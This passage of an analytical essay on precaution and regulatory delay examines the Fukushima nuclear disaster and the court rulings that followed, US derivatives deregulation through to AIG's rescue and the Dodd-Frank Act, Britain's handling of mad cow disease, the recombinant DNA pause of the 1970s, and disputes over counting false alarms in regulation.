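The earthquake of 11 March 2011 had a magnitude of 9.0, the largest ever recorded in Japan. It cut the station off from the grid, and the tsunami then flooded the ground around Units 1 to 4 to a depth of up to 5.5 metres. The fuel in Units 1, 2 and 3 overheated and melted, and hydrogen explosions wrecked several buildings. About 150,000 people had to leave their homes. According to a Supreme Court judge in 2022, no resident was reported to have died from radiation, but some died because of the evacuation.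 They included 44 hospital patients, whose deaths were the subject of the later criminal case.

The court's estimate of 13.3 trillion yen consisted of 7.1 trillion for compensation, 4.6 trillion for decontamination and 1.6 trillion for dismantling the plant and treating its contaminated water. The estimate included only costs that were already fairly certain. TEPCO's shareholders later put the total at 23.4 trillion yen.

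In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which was independent of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Its new standards took effect in July 2013 and applied to both old and new reactors. Operators had to keep seawater out, seal important rooms in case it got in, and provide backup power.

Under some of the new requirements, a reactor had to shut down if its operator missed a deadline. The review that began in 2006 had no such penalty. CNIC, which campaigns against nuclear power, reports in *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster* that in 2025 TEPCO gave up its plan to restart Unit 7 first at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, because it had not built a required emergency facility and would have had to shut the reactor down again by October.

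### Was the accident preventable?

NAIIC called the accident a man-made disaster that "could and should have been foreseen and prevented". It blamed collusion between TEPCO and its regulators more than any individual. Hindsight bias probably influenced that verdict. The 2004 poll helps correct for that bias because its respondents answered before the accident.

In June 2022 the Supreme Court of Japan ruled by three votes to one that the state did not owe compensation to people whose homes the accident had contaminated. The majority accepted the 2008 calculation as reasonable, but did not decide whether the government should have foreseen the tsunami. It reasoned that if the government had ordered TEPCO to act, TEPCO would probably have built a sea wall for the calculated wave, mainly on the south-east side. The real earthquake released more than 20 times as much energy as the predicted one,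 and the water also came over the east side. The majority concluded that the wall would probably not have kept the water out, so the plaintiffs had not shown that the lack of an order caused the accident.

Justice Mamoru Miura dissented. The calculation had put the water on the east side only slightly below ground level, so he argued that a sensible safety margin would have required a wall there too. He added that a wall would have taken years to build, and NISA could not leave the generators exposed in the meantime. Plants in Japan and abroad had already sealed some doors and openings against water. In his view, NISA could have known all this by about July 2003.

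The majority's argument about the wall is strong, but its argument about watertight doors is weaker because it relied on what power companies usually did before 2011 rather than what would have worked. Still, nobody has shown that the doors would have held. TEPCO would probably have designed them for the calculated depth of about 2.6 metres near the buildings, and the actual flood was twice as deep. The Tokyo High Court found that even the doors at Tokai Daini were not properly watertight.

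Courts also disagreed about TEPCO's executives. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay the company 13.3 trillion yen. It held that the 2002 evaluation had "a considerable scientific reliability", according to the Asahi Shimbun's *'Angry' court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs' inaction* (2022). The High Court overturned that order on 6 June 2025. Three months earlier, the Supreme Court of Japan (2025) had upheld the acquittal of Muto and another former executive, Ichiro Takekuro, in the criminal case. The law professor Masahide Maeda (2025) considered that outcome predictable under settled negligence law.

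Nobody had proved that TEPCO could have finished its defences between 2008 and 2011, so both 2025 decisions depended on whether the executives should have shut the plant down despite the loss of power. TEPCO's two Fukushima plants supplied power equal to about 23 percent of its customers' demand. The judges held that only strong evidence of a real and pressing danger could have obliged the executives to give up that supply, and that the disputed evaluation did not provide it. The Tokyo High Court added that even the engineers who wanted defences had felt no urgency and had mainly hoped to pass NISA's review.

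That reasoning may be right for deciding whether to convict people or make them pay trillions of yen, but it is a poor guide for a regulator because it bases the amount of evidence needed on the most expensive response, even though cheaper ones were available.

The easiest step was to tell the regulator. In a separate opinion in the criminal case, Justice Koichi Kusano argued that TEPCO had a duty to report the 15.7-metre result promptly. The government could then have ordered defences. Each reactor had to stop for inspection at least every 13 months and, under such an order, could not have restarted until it complied, so all four reactors might have been shut down when the tsunami came. Kusano acknowledged that the government might not have given the order, a reasonable doubt given NISA's conduct since 2002.

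The evidence available in 2008 did not show that a large tsunami was imminent, and no expert TEPCO consulted asked it to stop the reactors. But everyone involved knew that, whichever seismologists were right, a single flood could disable the emergency power of four reactors at once.

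## Financial derivatives in the United States, 1994 to 2010

American financial regulators lost their power over most privately traded derivatives, whereas Japan's nuclear regulator kept the power to order tsunami defences but failed to use it. In 1998 one agency asked whether it should regulate these derivatives, and Congress barred it for a few months from making new rules while other officials studied the question. In 2000 Congress removed most of the market from regulation. It reversed that decision in 2010, after the government had rescued the insurer American International Group (AIG).

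### How private contracts link firms

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. Some derivatives have standard terms and trade on exchanges. When two firms negotiate one privately, it is an over-the-counter derivative.

The most common derivative is the interest-rate swap. Suppose a company agrees to pay a bank 5 percent a year on $10 million, and the bank agrees to pay the company the market rate on the same sum. If the market rate is 6 percent, the bank pays the company the difference, $100,000 a year. The $10 million, called the notional amount, never changes hands, so it greatly overstates what either side is likely to lose.

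A credit default swap works like insurance on a loan or bond. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. But the buyer does not have to own the debt, so any number of firms can bet on the same borrower.

Suppose Bank A lends $100 million to a property developer and buys protection against default from Dealer B. Dealer B buys the same protection from Insurer C for a slightly lower fee, so its two contracts appear to cancel out. The developer defaults and the loan becomes worthless. Insurer C owes $100 million but has only $20 million, so it pays that and fails. Dealer B adds its own $50 million, pays Bank A $70 million and fails too. Bank A loses $30 million, which bankrupts it too if it had only $25 million of capital. Bank A never dealt with Insurer C and may not have known that Dealer B relied on it. Other lenders cannot see who owes what to whom,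 so they may stop lending even to healthy firms.

### The warning of 1994

In May 1994 the General Accounting Office, which conducts investigations for Congress, warned of this kind of chain reaction. GAO (1994) found that 15 closely linked dealers accounted for much of the American over-the-counter business. Seven were banks, five securities firms and three insurers, including AIG. If one suddenly failed, the damage could spread to the others and to federally insured banks. In *Financial Derivatives*, Bowsher (1994) told a House subcommittee that the government would probably step in during a severe crisis, possibly at taxpayers' expense.

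Banks had to undergo federal inspections of their derivatives business and hold capital against losses. Neither requirement applied to the insurers' derivatives affiliates, although insurers' derivatives volume had doubled between 1990 and 1992 while the banks' had grown by 41 percent. GAO urged Congress to put every major dealer under federal supervision, starting with the affiliates of insurers and securities firms.

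GAO had good evidence that dealers were closely linked but less evidence that these links would cause a disaster. No major dealer had failed, and the large known losses had fallen on customers. A German commodities firm, for example, had needed about $2 billion in help from more than 120 banks. The dealers complained that GAO's recommendations went beyond its evidence, according to *GAO's Calls for Federal Regulation of Derivatives Are Unfounded* in American Banker. Their trade association also predicted that the recommendations would raise costs and reduce the supply of derivatives. GAO disputed the claim about supply in its *Response to the International Swaps and Derivatives Association Position Paper* (1994).

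Congress did not adopt the main recommendation of GAO's *Financial Derivatives* (1994). According to the report's online record, voluntary action by six securities firms had removed the urgency "in the absence of any major market catastrophe". The firms had agreed to share estimates of their risks with regulators, but none of them was an insurer. A few years without a catastrophe were also weak evidence about a type of failure that might happen only once in several decades.

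### The 1998 request for comment

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures exchanges, had exempted most swaps from its rules in 1993. On 7 May 1998 its chair, Brooksley Born, asked the public whether that approach still made sense. The notional amount of the main types had grown to $28.7 trillion by mid-1997, about two and a half times its level at the end of 1994. The CFTC's *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998) put the contracts' market value at about 3 percent of the notional amount, or $860 billion.

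Born was gathering evidence and had not proposed a rule. The document contained dozens of questions, including whether dealers should hold more capital, keep particular records or report their trades. The agency said it had "no preconceived result in mind" and might loosen its rules instead of tightening them. Existing exemptions would stay in force, and any new restrictions would apply only to future contracts.

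The same day, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and Arthur Levitt, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), issued a joint statement opposing her. They said they had grave concerns, questioned whether the CFTC had authority over these contracts, and offered to seek legislation to clarify the contracts' legal status.

Their main worry was that swaps might not be legally enforceable. A futures contract was generally valid only if it traded on an approved exchange, and nobody had settled whether swaps were legally futures. If a court ruled that they were, a firm that had lost money on a swap might be able to refuse to pay. The CFTC's exemption protected most swaps from this outcome, but the agency had no power to exempt futures on individual securities, so swaps tied to securities, including credit swaps, were especially vulnerable. The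 securities industry's trade association argued that Congress had reserved the question of regulating swaps for itself (SIA, 1998).

Opponents also feared that regulation would drive business to London or elsewhere. GAO had accepted in 1994 that this could happen if dealers considered the rules too severe, and had called for coordination with other countries. Opponents further argued that the firms trading these contracts were large and skilled enough to judge each other's finances and demand collateral, so they did not need the protection that small investors did.

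Legal uncertainty was a real problem, and Born's promise to leave the exemptions in place could not bind a court. The point that skilled traders could look after their own interests was weaker, because GAO had mainly warned of harm to the banking system and taxpayers, who had no say in the contracts.

### Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management was a hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment fund for institutions and wealthy people. Two of its partners won the Nobel prize in economics in 1997. At the end of August 1998, the fund held about $125 billion in assets, more than 25 times its capital at the start of the year, and derivatives with a notional amount of about $1.4 trillion.

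Markets moved sharply against the fund after Russia defaulted on its debt that August. The fund lost more than 90 percent of its capital, according to GAO's *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999). The Federal Reserve feared that a rapid sale of the fund's positions would disrupt already unsettled markets. On 23 September, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought together 14 banks and securities firms, which put in $3.6 billion of their own money to keep the fund going.

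The public could still comment on Born's questions at the time, because CFTC (1998) had extended the deadline to 13 October. But a week after the rescue, the chairmen of the House and Senate agriculture committees asked the President's Working Group on Financial Markets to study derivatives instead. The group consisted of Born, Rubin, Greenspan and Levitt. One of the chairmen later told a Senate hearing that they had acted because of both the fund's near-collapse and signs that the CFTC might regulate alone.

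In October, at the request of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC, Congress barred the CFTC from issuing new rules on swaps until 30 March 1999. The House of Representatives' *Financial Markets Reassurance Act of 1998* (1998), a bill introduced on 6 August, before the fund's rescue, would have imposed a similar freeze for up to 14 months. The fund's near-failure therefore did not cause the freeze, but it did not persuade Congress to abandon the plan either.

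The freeze's end date only marked when the CFTC would regain its power. Nobody had to decide by then whether the market needed regulation, so the freeze was not a time-limited deferral.

In April 1999 the Working Group issued its report on the hedge fund, *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), which all four members, including Born, endorsed in a signed letter. The group found that the fund's investors, creditors and trading partners had not effectively checked its risks. Lenders had since become more careful, but the group warned that "even painful lessons recede from memory with time". It recommended more public disclosure and wider powers to obtain information from unregulated affiliates of securities and futures firms.

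Skilled firms had not restrained each other in this episode, despite the claim that they would. Opponents of regulation could still point out that the system had survived and that private firms had paid for the rescue.

### From a study to a statutory bar

Born left office in June 1999. In November the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, which now included her successor, William Rainer, and the new Treasury Secretary, Lawrence Summers, unanimously advised Congress to exclude most financial swaps between large or sophisticated parties from the Commodity Exchange Act, the CFTC's governing law. The group's report, *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act* (1999), stated that there was "no compelling evidence of problems" that would justify regulating privately negotiated swaps under the Act.

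The group now concluded that dealers had generally managed the risk that their trading partners would fail effectively. It acknowledged that a few dealers belonged to insurance or energy companies outside banking and securities regulation. Because these dealers had a small share of the market, the group recommended only continued monitoring and did not propose new powers to obtain information from them.

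The evidence also came mostly from contracts other than credit default swaps, which were still new. Interest-rate and currency derivatives made up 98 percent of the notional amount at the end of 1998. Experience with interest-rate swaps could not show how credit default swaps would perform in a wave of defaults, yet the proposed exclusion covered both.

The Working Group accepted that some regulation might become necessary later. In *PWGFM Report on OTC Derivatives*, a memo to a member of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, Williams (1999) noted that the question of who would then regulate the market "is left open".

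Congress passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act in December 2000 as part of a large spending bill. The act followed the Working Group's general approach, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000* explains, but went further in places. It exempted many energy contracts, although the Working Group had wanted to keep contracts on commodities with limited supplies under the CFTC. It also overrode state gambling laws that might have applied to swaps, much as some federal politicians have since tried to bar states from regulating AI.

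The SEC could still prosecute fraud involving swaps tied to securities, but the act barred it from requiring reporting or record-keeping on those swaps to prevent fraud. Congress had thus ruled out one way of gathering evidence about a market whose main danger was that nobody could see all the links between firms.

Under the 2000 act, regulators who found a problem would need a new law before they could act. Congress could have provided legal certainty and left the regulators' powers alone. The Working Group had separately recommended that nobody should be able to escape a swap merely because it failed to meet the terms of an exemption, and Congress could have enacted that protection by itself.

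### AIG

The notional amount of credit default swaps grew from about $6 trillion at the end of 2004 to $58 trillion three years later. AIG's derivatives affiliate, AIG Financial Products, had sold protection on nearly $80 billion of securities backed mostly by American mortgages. The protection covered only the safest slices, which would lose money only after investors in the other slices had lost everything they put in. A company model gave 99.85 percent confidence that the safest slices would suffer no real losses, even in a severe recession. The affiliate left most of the risk unhedged and posted no collateral at the outset.

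AIG got into trouble before most of these securities had defaulted. Many of its contracts required it to hand over collateral if the securities fell in value or if rating agencies downgraded AIG. As house prices fell, AIG's trading partners demanded billions of dollars in collateral. The agencies cut its rating on 15 September 2008, the day the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. The next day, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion in return for a stake of nearly 80 percent.

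AIG lost $99 billion in 2008. Government commitments to the company peaked at about $182 billion. The government later recovered its money with a profit of nearly $23 billion, but nobody knew in 2008 how much AIG would repay, so the profit does not measure the risk the public took that year.

AIG's problems came from securities lending as well as derivatives. Its life insurance companies had lent out securities and invested much of the cash they received in mortgage bonds. When the borrowers wanted their cash back, AIG could not sell the bonds fast enough. By the end of 2008, about $44 billion of the rescue money had gone to these borrowers and about $50 billion to buyers of credit default swaps.

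AIG did have a federal supervisor. Because it had opened a savings bank, the Office of Thrift Supervision oversaw the whole group. The office's acting director, Scott Polakoff, told Congress in 2009 that it should have stopped AIG sooner from selling such swaps.

### The rules of 2010

The Dodd-Frank Act, signed in July 2010, repealed most of the exclusions for swaps. It gave the CFTC authority over most of them and the SEC authority over those tied to individual securities, and imposed three main duties:

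- **Clearing:** Many standardised swaps must go through a clearing house, which becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer. If one firm fails, the clearing house uses that firm's collateral first and then a fund to which its members contribute.
- **Margin:** Firms must post collateral when they make a trade and add more as its value moves against them. Regulators set separate margin rules for swaps that do not go through a clearing house.
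- **Reporting:** Firms must report their swaps to central databases that regulators can inspect.

Major dealers must also register and hold capital. Companies that use swaps to reduce ordinary business risks, such as an airline worried about fuel prices, can usually avoid the clearing requirement.

In the example of the three firms, suppose the developer's finances weaken and replacing Insurer C's protection would now cost $30 million. Under a margin rule, Insurer C has to hand Dealer B $30 million but has only $20 million, so it fails early. Dealer B keeps the $20 million, adds $10 million of its own and buys protection elsewhere, so Dealer B and Bank A survive.

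Clearing houses reduce the danger from any one trader but concentrate risk in themselves, so regulators have to supervise them closely. The CFTC had pointed out this drawback in 1998, as had the Working Group in 1999. Fears of losing business to other countries became less pressing once the Group of 20 large economies agreed in 2009 to require clearing for standardised contracts.

### How much derivatives mattered in 2008

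Congress created the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in 2009 to investigate the causes of the crisis. In January 2011, six of its ten members concluded that over-the-counter derivatives had contributed significantly to it, and called the 2000 act "a key turning point in the march toward the financial crisis". They gave three reasons. Credit default swaps made risky mortgage securities look safe, which helped banks sell them. The swaps also let investors make more bets on the same mortgages, which multiplied the losses when borrowers defaulted. And once firms began to fail, nobody knew which other firms their derivatives contracts might bring down.

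Born was one of the six, so she was judging a dispute she had taken part in. The other four members dissented. Three of them, Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas, listed ten essential causes, among them a worldwide credit bubble, a housing bubble and firms with too little capital. They rejected weak American regulation as the main explanation, partly because European countries with different rules also had housing bubbles and failing banks. But they accepted that fear that one firm's failure would harm its trading partners was an essential part of the crisis.

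In a separate dissent, Peter Wallison blamed federal housing policy for encouraging risky mortgages. He considered AIG an exception. When Lehman failed, traders settled $72 billion of registered credit default swaps on its debt by paying a net total of about $5.2 billion, because most of the contracts cancelled each other out.

The economist René Stulz argued in 2010 that credit default swaps had not caused the crisis, and that the swaps market had worked well during much of the crisis's first year. On this view, banks were in trouble because they had borrowed heavily to hold mortgage securities, and they would have lost money on those even without derivatives. Other economists, including Gary Gorton, put more weight on a panic among short-term lenders, who stopped funding banks because they could not tell which ones held bad mortgages.

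The evidence suggests that mortgage losses and short-term borrowing were the main causes of the crisis. Derivatives probably made it worse, especially through AIG and the additional bets on mortgages. These bets can do harm even though one side gains what the other loses, because the loser may be a large firm that cannot pay.

It is harder to show that regulation in 1998 would have prevented the damage. Born's agency would have had to turn its questions into rules, defend them in court and apply them to a type of contract that then barely existed. AIG's swaps were too specialised for a clearing house to handle easily. A required 5 percent deposit would have tied up about $4 billion, which AIG could have afforded, since it had almost $96 billion of shareholders' equity at the end of 2007. GAO's 1994 proposal to examine insurers' derivatives affiliates and set capital standards for them addressed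 the weak point more directly, though the record of AIG's eventual supervisor suggests that examiners might still have missed it.

Requiring dealers to report their exposures was a more modest option and would have been useful whichever side was right about the risk. If dealers had reported their largest exposures from 1998, regulators might have noticed how much mortgage protection AIG was selling while the sales were still under way. AIG stopped taking on most new mortgage risk of this kind in early 2006, more than two years before its rescue.

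## Harms smaller than feared: mad cow disease, recombinant DNA and false alarms

Serious harm followed each of the delays described so far, which is largely why courts, commissions and historians examined them. When a government waits and nothing happens, nobody holds an inquiry. The result is selection bias, because the cases were chosen by how they ended. Suppose scientists issue 100 warnings, 20 of them correct, and governments wait every time. A historian who studies only the 20 disasters will conclude that waiting always fails, although in the other 80 cases it avoided unnecessary rules.

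### Collections of neglected warnings

The best-known collection is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the second volume of a project that began in 2001. The first volume covered 14 hazards, including asbestos, sulphur dioxide, ozone-depleting gases and mad cow disease. Its twelve lessons include monitoring health and the environment over the long term, comparing a technology with its alternatives, and keeping regulators independent of interested parties. The second volume added leaded petrol, mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan, tobacco smoke, the pesticide DDT, and newer, more disputed worries such as mobile phones and nanotechnology.

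The editors and their advisers chose the topics and commissioned people who had already studied each hazard extensively. The agency acknowledges that most of the cases are "false negatives", in which nobody acted on early warnings. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner report that the editors of the first volume asked industry for examples of needless precaution but received none they thought suitable.

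Such histories are good evidence of how delay happens, including who knew what and when, which studies nobody funded, and how companies disputed the findings. They cannot show how often waiting is a mistake. Nor can they show which warnings deserve belief, because false alarms may involve a lone scientist and a dismissive manufacturer just as often. The project is not neutral either. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* attributes opposition to the precautionary principle to vested interests and to scientists who wait for very strong evidence before accepting that something causes harm.

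To correct for this bias, it helps to look at cases in which the harm turned out smaller than people feared.

### Mad cow disease in Britain

In November 1986 pathologists at Britain's Central Veterinary Laboratory identified a new, fatal cattle disease. Sick cows stumbled and became nervous or aggressive, and their brains were full of tiny holes. The disease, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), resembled scrapie, which had killed sheep for more than two centuries without known harm to people. Most scientists now think the cause of such diseases is a prion, a misfolded protein that makes normal copies of the same protein misfold too. Ordinary cooking does not destroy prions.

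By the end of 1987 the government epidemiologist John Wilesmith had traced the epidemic to meat and bone meal, a protein feed made partly from cattle carcasses. The government acted quickly, banning it from cattle and sheep feed in July 1988. The ban did more than any other measure to end the epidemic, but it worked slowly because the disease takes about five years to appear and mills kept contaminating cattle feed with traces of the meal they still used in pig and poultry feed.

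The agriculture ministry was slower to examine the risk to people. It did not consult the Department of Health until March 1988, and the two departments then appointed a working party of four scientists under Sir Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist. The government followed the working party's early advice and ordered farmers to give up visibly sick cattle for destruction. In February 1989 the working party reported that the risk to people appeared remote, mainly because the sheep disease scrapie had never infected anyone. It added that if this judgement was wrong, "the implications would be extremely serious".

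Under the report's recommendations, infected cattle that still looked healthy continued to enter the food supply, and the working party saw no need for a general ban on eating their brains. Ministers went further than their advisers. In November 1989 they banned the brain, spinal cord and several other organs from human food, which was probably the most important step they took to protect people. But they presented the ban as an extra precaution that the science did not strictly require, and slaughterhouses and inspectors did not treat it as urgent. In 1995 unannounced inspections found widespread failures, including carcasses that inspectors had passed with pieces of spinal cord still attached. Until that December, processors could also use machines to strip the last scraps of meat from the backbone.

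In May 1990 vets reported a disease similar to BSE in a pet cat. Cats had never been known to catch scrapie, so the comparison with scrapie became less reassuring. The same month the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras, and the Chief Medical Officer said everyone could eat beef safely.

In 1990, following the working party's advice, the government set up a unit in Edinburgh whose findings could prove it wrong. The unit tracked Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a rare and fatal human brain disease related to scrapie that usually affects people in their sixties. By early 1996 it had found ten patients with an unfamiliar form of the disease, all under 42. On 20 March the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that the most likely explanation was exposure to BSE before the offal ban of 1989. A week later the European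 Union banned British beef exports worldwide. Britain barred cattle over 30 months old from the food supply, because older animals were more likely to carry an advanced infection, and destroyed more than 4 million of them over the next decade.

### How many people would die

Researchers estimated in 1996 that about 900,000 cattle had caught BSE, and that people had eaten most of them before the animals showed symptoms. Nobody knew how much infected tissue would infect a person, or how long the human disease took to appear. In January 1997 Simon Cousens and colleagues calculated in *Nature* that the eventual number of human cases could be anywhere from 75 to 80,000. In 2000 Azra Ghani and colleagues gave a range of 63 to 136,000.

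The ranges were so wide because the handful of early cases was consistent with both a small outbreak and an enormous epidemic. If the disease took about ten years to appear, most people infected in the late 1980s would fall ill by 2000, so a small number of cases by then implied a small total. If it took 40 years, the same cases could be the start of an enormous epidemic. The ambiguity was so extreme that competent modellers could defend totals a thousand times apart. Only time could reduce it, because each year without a surge ruled out some of the worst scenarios. In 2001 Alain-Jacques Valleron and colleagues used the patients' young age to argue for a total of about 200.

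Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, the human form of mad cow disease, has killed 178 people in the United Kingdom, with deaths peaking at 28 in 2000. A few more cases may follow. Nearly all the patients whose genes doctors tested shared a genetic variant that about 40 percent of the population carries, and people with other variants may take longer to fall ill. A 2013 survey of stored appendixes found abnormal prion protein in about 1 in 2,000. But a large second wave now looks unlikely, because more than 35 years have passed since exposure peaked.

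### The Phillips Inquiry and the later measures

A public inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips reported in October 2000 that the government had not lied, that its measures were sensible, and that most of the officials deserved credit. But the measures had sometimes come late, and officials had often enforced them badly. The ministry had restricted information about the new disease in the first half of 1987, when other scientists might have helped. Officials later cited the Southwood report as if it had settled the question, though it was a provisional opinion based on thin evidence. The inquiry concluded that the "campaign of reassurance was a mistake", because people felt betrayed when the truth came out.

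The low death toll does not show that the reassurance was justified. People turned out to be hard to infect with BSE, which nobody knew in 1989, and the offal ban reduced the amount of infected tissue they ate. Southwood's best guess was reasonable, since people had lived with scrapie for two centuries without any known infections. It was less reasonable to keep selling cattle brains for human food for almost three years after the disease was identified, when removing them cost little and the working party itself had said that an error in its assessment would be extremely serious.

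The emergency measures of 1996 are harder to judge, but they were defensible on the evidence available at the time. The number of sick cattle had already fallen by more than half since 1992, and the feed ban was dealing with the cause. The age limit and its associated schemes helped push the public cost of BSE to roughly £4 billion, which looks excessive if one considers only the 178 deaths, most of which resulted from earlier exposure. But a minister in 1996 could not rule out tens of thousands of deaths, inspectors had just shown that the existing controls were not fully effective, and foreign governments would not reopen their markets without drastic action.

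The duration of the controls on British beef was harder to justify. In December 1997 the government also banned the sale of beef on the bone, although its scientific advisers thought the risk very small, and kept the ban for two years. In 2003 the Food Standards Agency advised that the age limit on cattle sold for food was no longer proportionate and that tests on older cattle could replace it. Ministers did not make the change until November 2005, and the delay cost several hundred million pounds a year. The government had lost the public's trust by saying that beef was safe, so it could not easily say so again when this was nearly true.

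### The recombinant DNA pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing what they called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that caused tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people, and Berg postponed the experiment.

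In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. They admitted that the danger was only potential. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed to replace the pause with precautions matched to the estimated danger of each experiment. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this plan into guidelines in June 1976, which worked as follows:

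1. Physical containment had four levels, from ordinary good laboratory practice (P1) to sealed rooms with filtered air (P4).
2. Biological containment relied on weakened bacteria. One strain could survive only if researchers fed it substances that it would not find in the gut or in sewage.
3. A riskier experiment needed more of both. For some, a laboratory could accept a lower physical level if it used weaker bacteria.
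4. A few kinds of experiment, such as those with the genes for the most dangerous toxins, remained off limits.

Evidence then accumulated that most of the work was safer than the guidelines assumed. In 1977 infectious disease specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was so poorly adapted to the gut that inserted genes were very unlikely to make it cause epidemics. At the NIH, a team led by Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin tested the original fear directly. Under the highest level of containment, they put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. The mice that swallowed live bacteria did not become infected, and the viral DNA was far less infectious inside bacteria than the virus alone. The NIH relaxed its guidelines in stages from 1978, and by the early 1980s most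 experiments needed no special approval. In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by modified bacteria.

### Why the restrictions were easy to lift

The guidelines were a condition of NIH grants, so the agency's director could change them after giving public notice and getting a committee's advice. In 1977 and 1978, members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to write controls into law. If one had passed, Congress might have had to pass another act each time the controls were relaxed.

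Unlike Ethyl after 1926, the researchers also had a strong incentive to find out whether the danger was real, since good evidence of safety would loosen the restrictions on their own work. Because the guidelines allowed most experiments at some level of containment, scientists could study the hazard while the restrictions protected the public. An outright ban would have prevented them from gathering much of that evidence.

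Restrictions on recombinant DNA were easier to impose and later lift because the technology was new. No large industry depended on it yet, few people outside the laboratories lost anything from the pause, and nobody had built a business that relied on the restrictions. A government that restricts a product in daily use, such as beef, has more people to persuade, both when it imposes the restrictions and when it lifts them.

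Critics attacked Asilomar from two sides. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, soon came to think it was a mistake that had held up good research over imaginary dangers. Others thought the scientists had done too little. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that they were making public policy in private, and the biochemist Erwin Chargaff compared them to arsonists who had formed their own fire brigade. The agenda left out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people. The participants also knew that if they did not regulate themselves, politicians might. The historian Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that pressure from scientists and a young industry had relaxed the rules faster than the evidence justified.

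Watson was right that ordinary experiments were safe, but he could not have known it in 1974, when nobody had done the tests. The pause itself lasted seven months. The complaint that the wrong experts were consulted is stronger, because specialists in gut bacteria and epidemics might have corrected some of the fears in 1975 instead of 1977. The warning was also right about some experiments. NIH rules still require special approval to make bacteria that produce the most lethal toxins, or to give germs resistance to drugs that doctors need to treat them.

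### The search for false alarms

In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) searched the literature, mostly books by critics of regulation, and found 88 alleged cases of mistaken precaution. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted to reduce a suspected risk and scientists had since become highly confident (at least 67 percent) that the activity did not pose that risk. Hansen and Tickner list all 88 cases in the agency's 2013 volume.

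| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No regulation followed the alarm | 11 | Measles, mumps and rubella vaccine |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Action against one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu |

The swine flu case began in January 1976, when a new strain infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and one of them died. The virus resembled the one behind the pandemic of 1918 and 1919. No new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic, and two popular theories about flu cycles suggested that one was due. One member of the government's vaccine committee proposed making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic, but the committee did not properly discuss this. The committee's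 leaders feared that distribution would take too long. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the entire population.

Evidence that the 1976 swine flu virus was mild arrived before the US vaccination programme began. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, and four developed only minor symptoms. US officials still vaccinated about 40 million people. They stopped in December, after doctors linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By then they had reports of 107 cases, six of them fatal. The pandemic never came, and the government faced more than 4,100 lawsuits. Deciding in March to make the vaccine was a sensible precaution, but officials were wrong to treat making it and injecting it as a single decision, because they could have stored the doses and decided later whether to use them.

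The other false alarms were less dramatic. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize in case a fungus, southern corn leaf blight, destroyed as much of the crop as it had the year before. It destroyed less. In 1977 the government required a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin, which caused bladder tumours in rats through a mechanism that does not appear to operate in people. The Food and Drug Administration held back the use of radiation to kill germs in food after early animal studies suggested harm.

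Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them should not prevent precaution. They suggest that false alarms may also do less lasting damage than missed dangers, because regulators can catch them quickly. Two of their own cases fit this suggestion poorly. The saccharin warning stayed on packets until 2000, and American regulators approved no new uses of food irradiation between the late 1960s and 1983.

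### Objections to the count

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed Hansen and colleagues' search for false alarms but argued that its criteria labelled many unproven risks as "real". According to Cox, they treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as measurements and statistical associations as proven causes. Such criteria could make even a nonexistent risk look real, which would explain why the search found so few false alarms.

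How the list treats unsettled cases matters even more. Showing that something is harmless is much harder than showing that it is harmful, so a false alarm may remain unsettled for decades. If only eight of the 32 unsettled cases proved to be harmless activities that governments had restricted, the number of false alarms would triple. But the unsettled cases also include a real harm, mad cow disease, even though scientists broadly accepted by 2013 that it had killed people.

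A list of critics' complaints is also poor evidence of how often regulators go wrong. It shows that many of the complaints were weak, but it leaves out false alarms that no critic wrote about. The early limits on recombinant DNA research, a strong candidate for a false alarm, are not among the 88. Nobody counted missed dangers in the same way, so the claim that they are far more common than false alarms depends on comparing two lists compiled under different rules.

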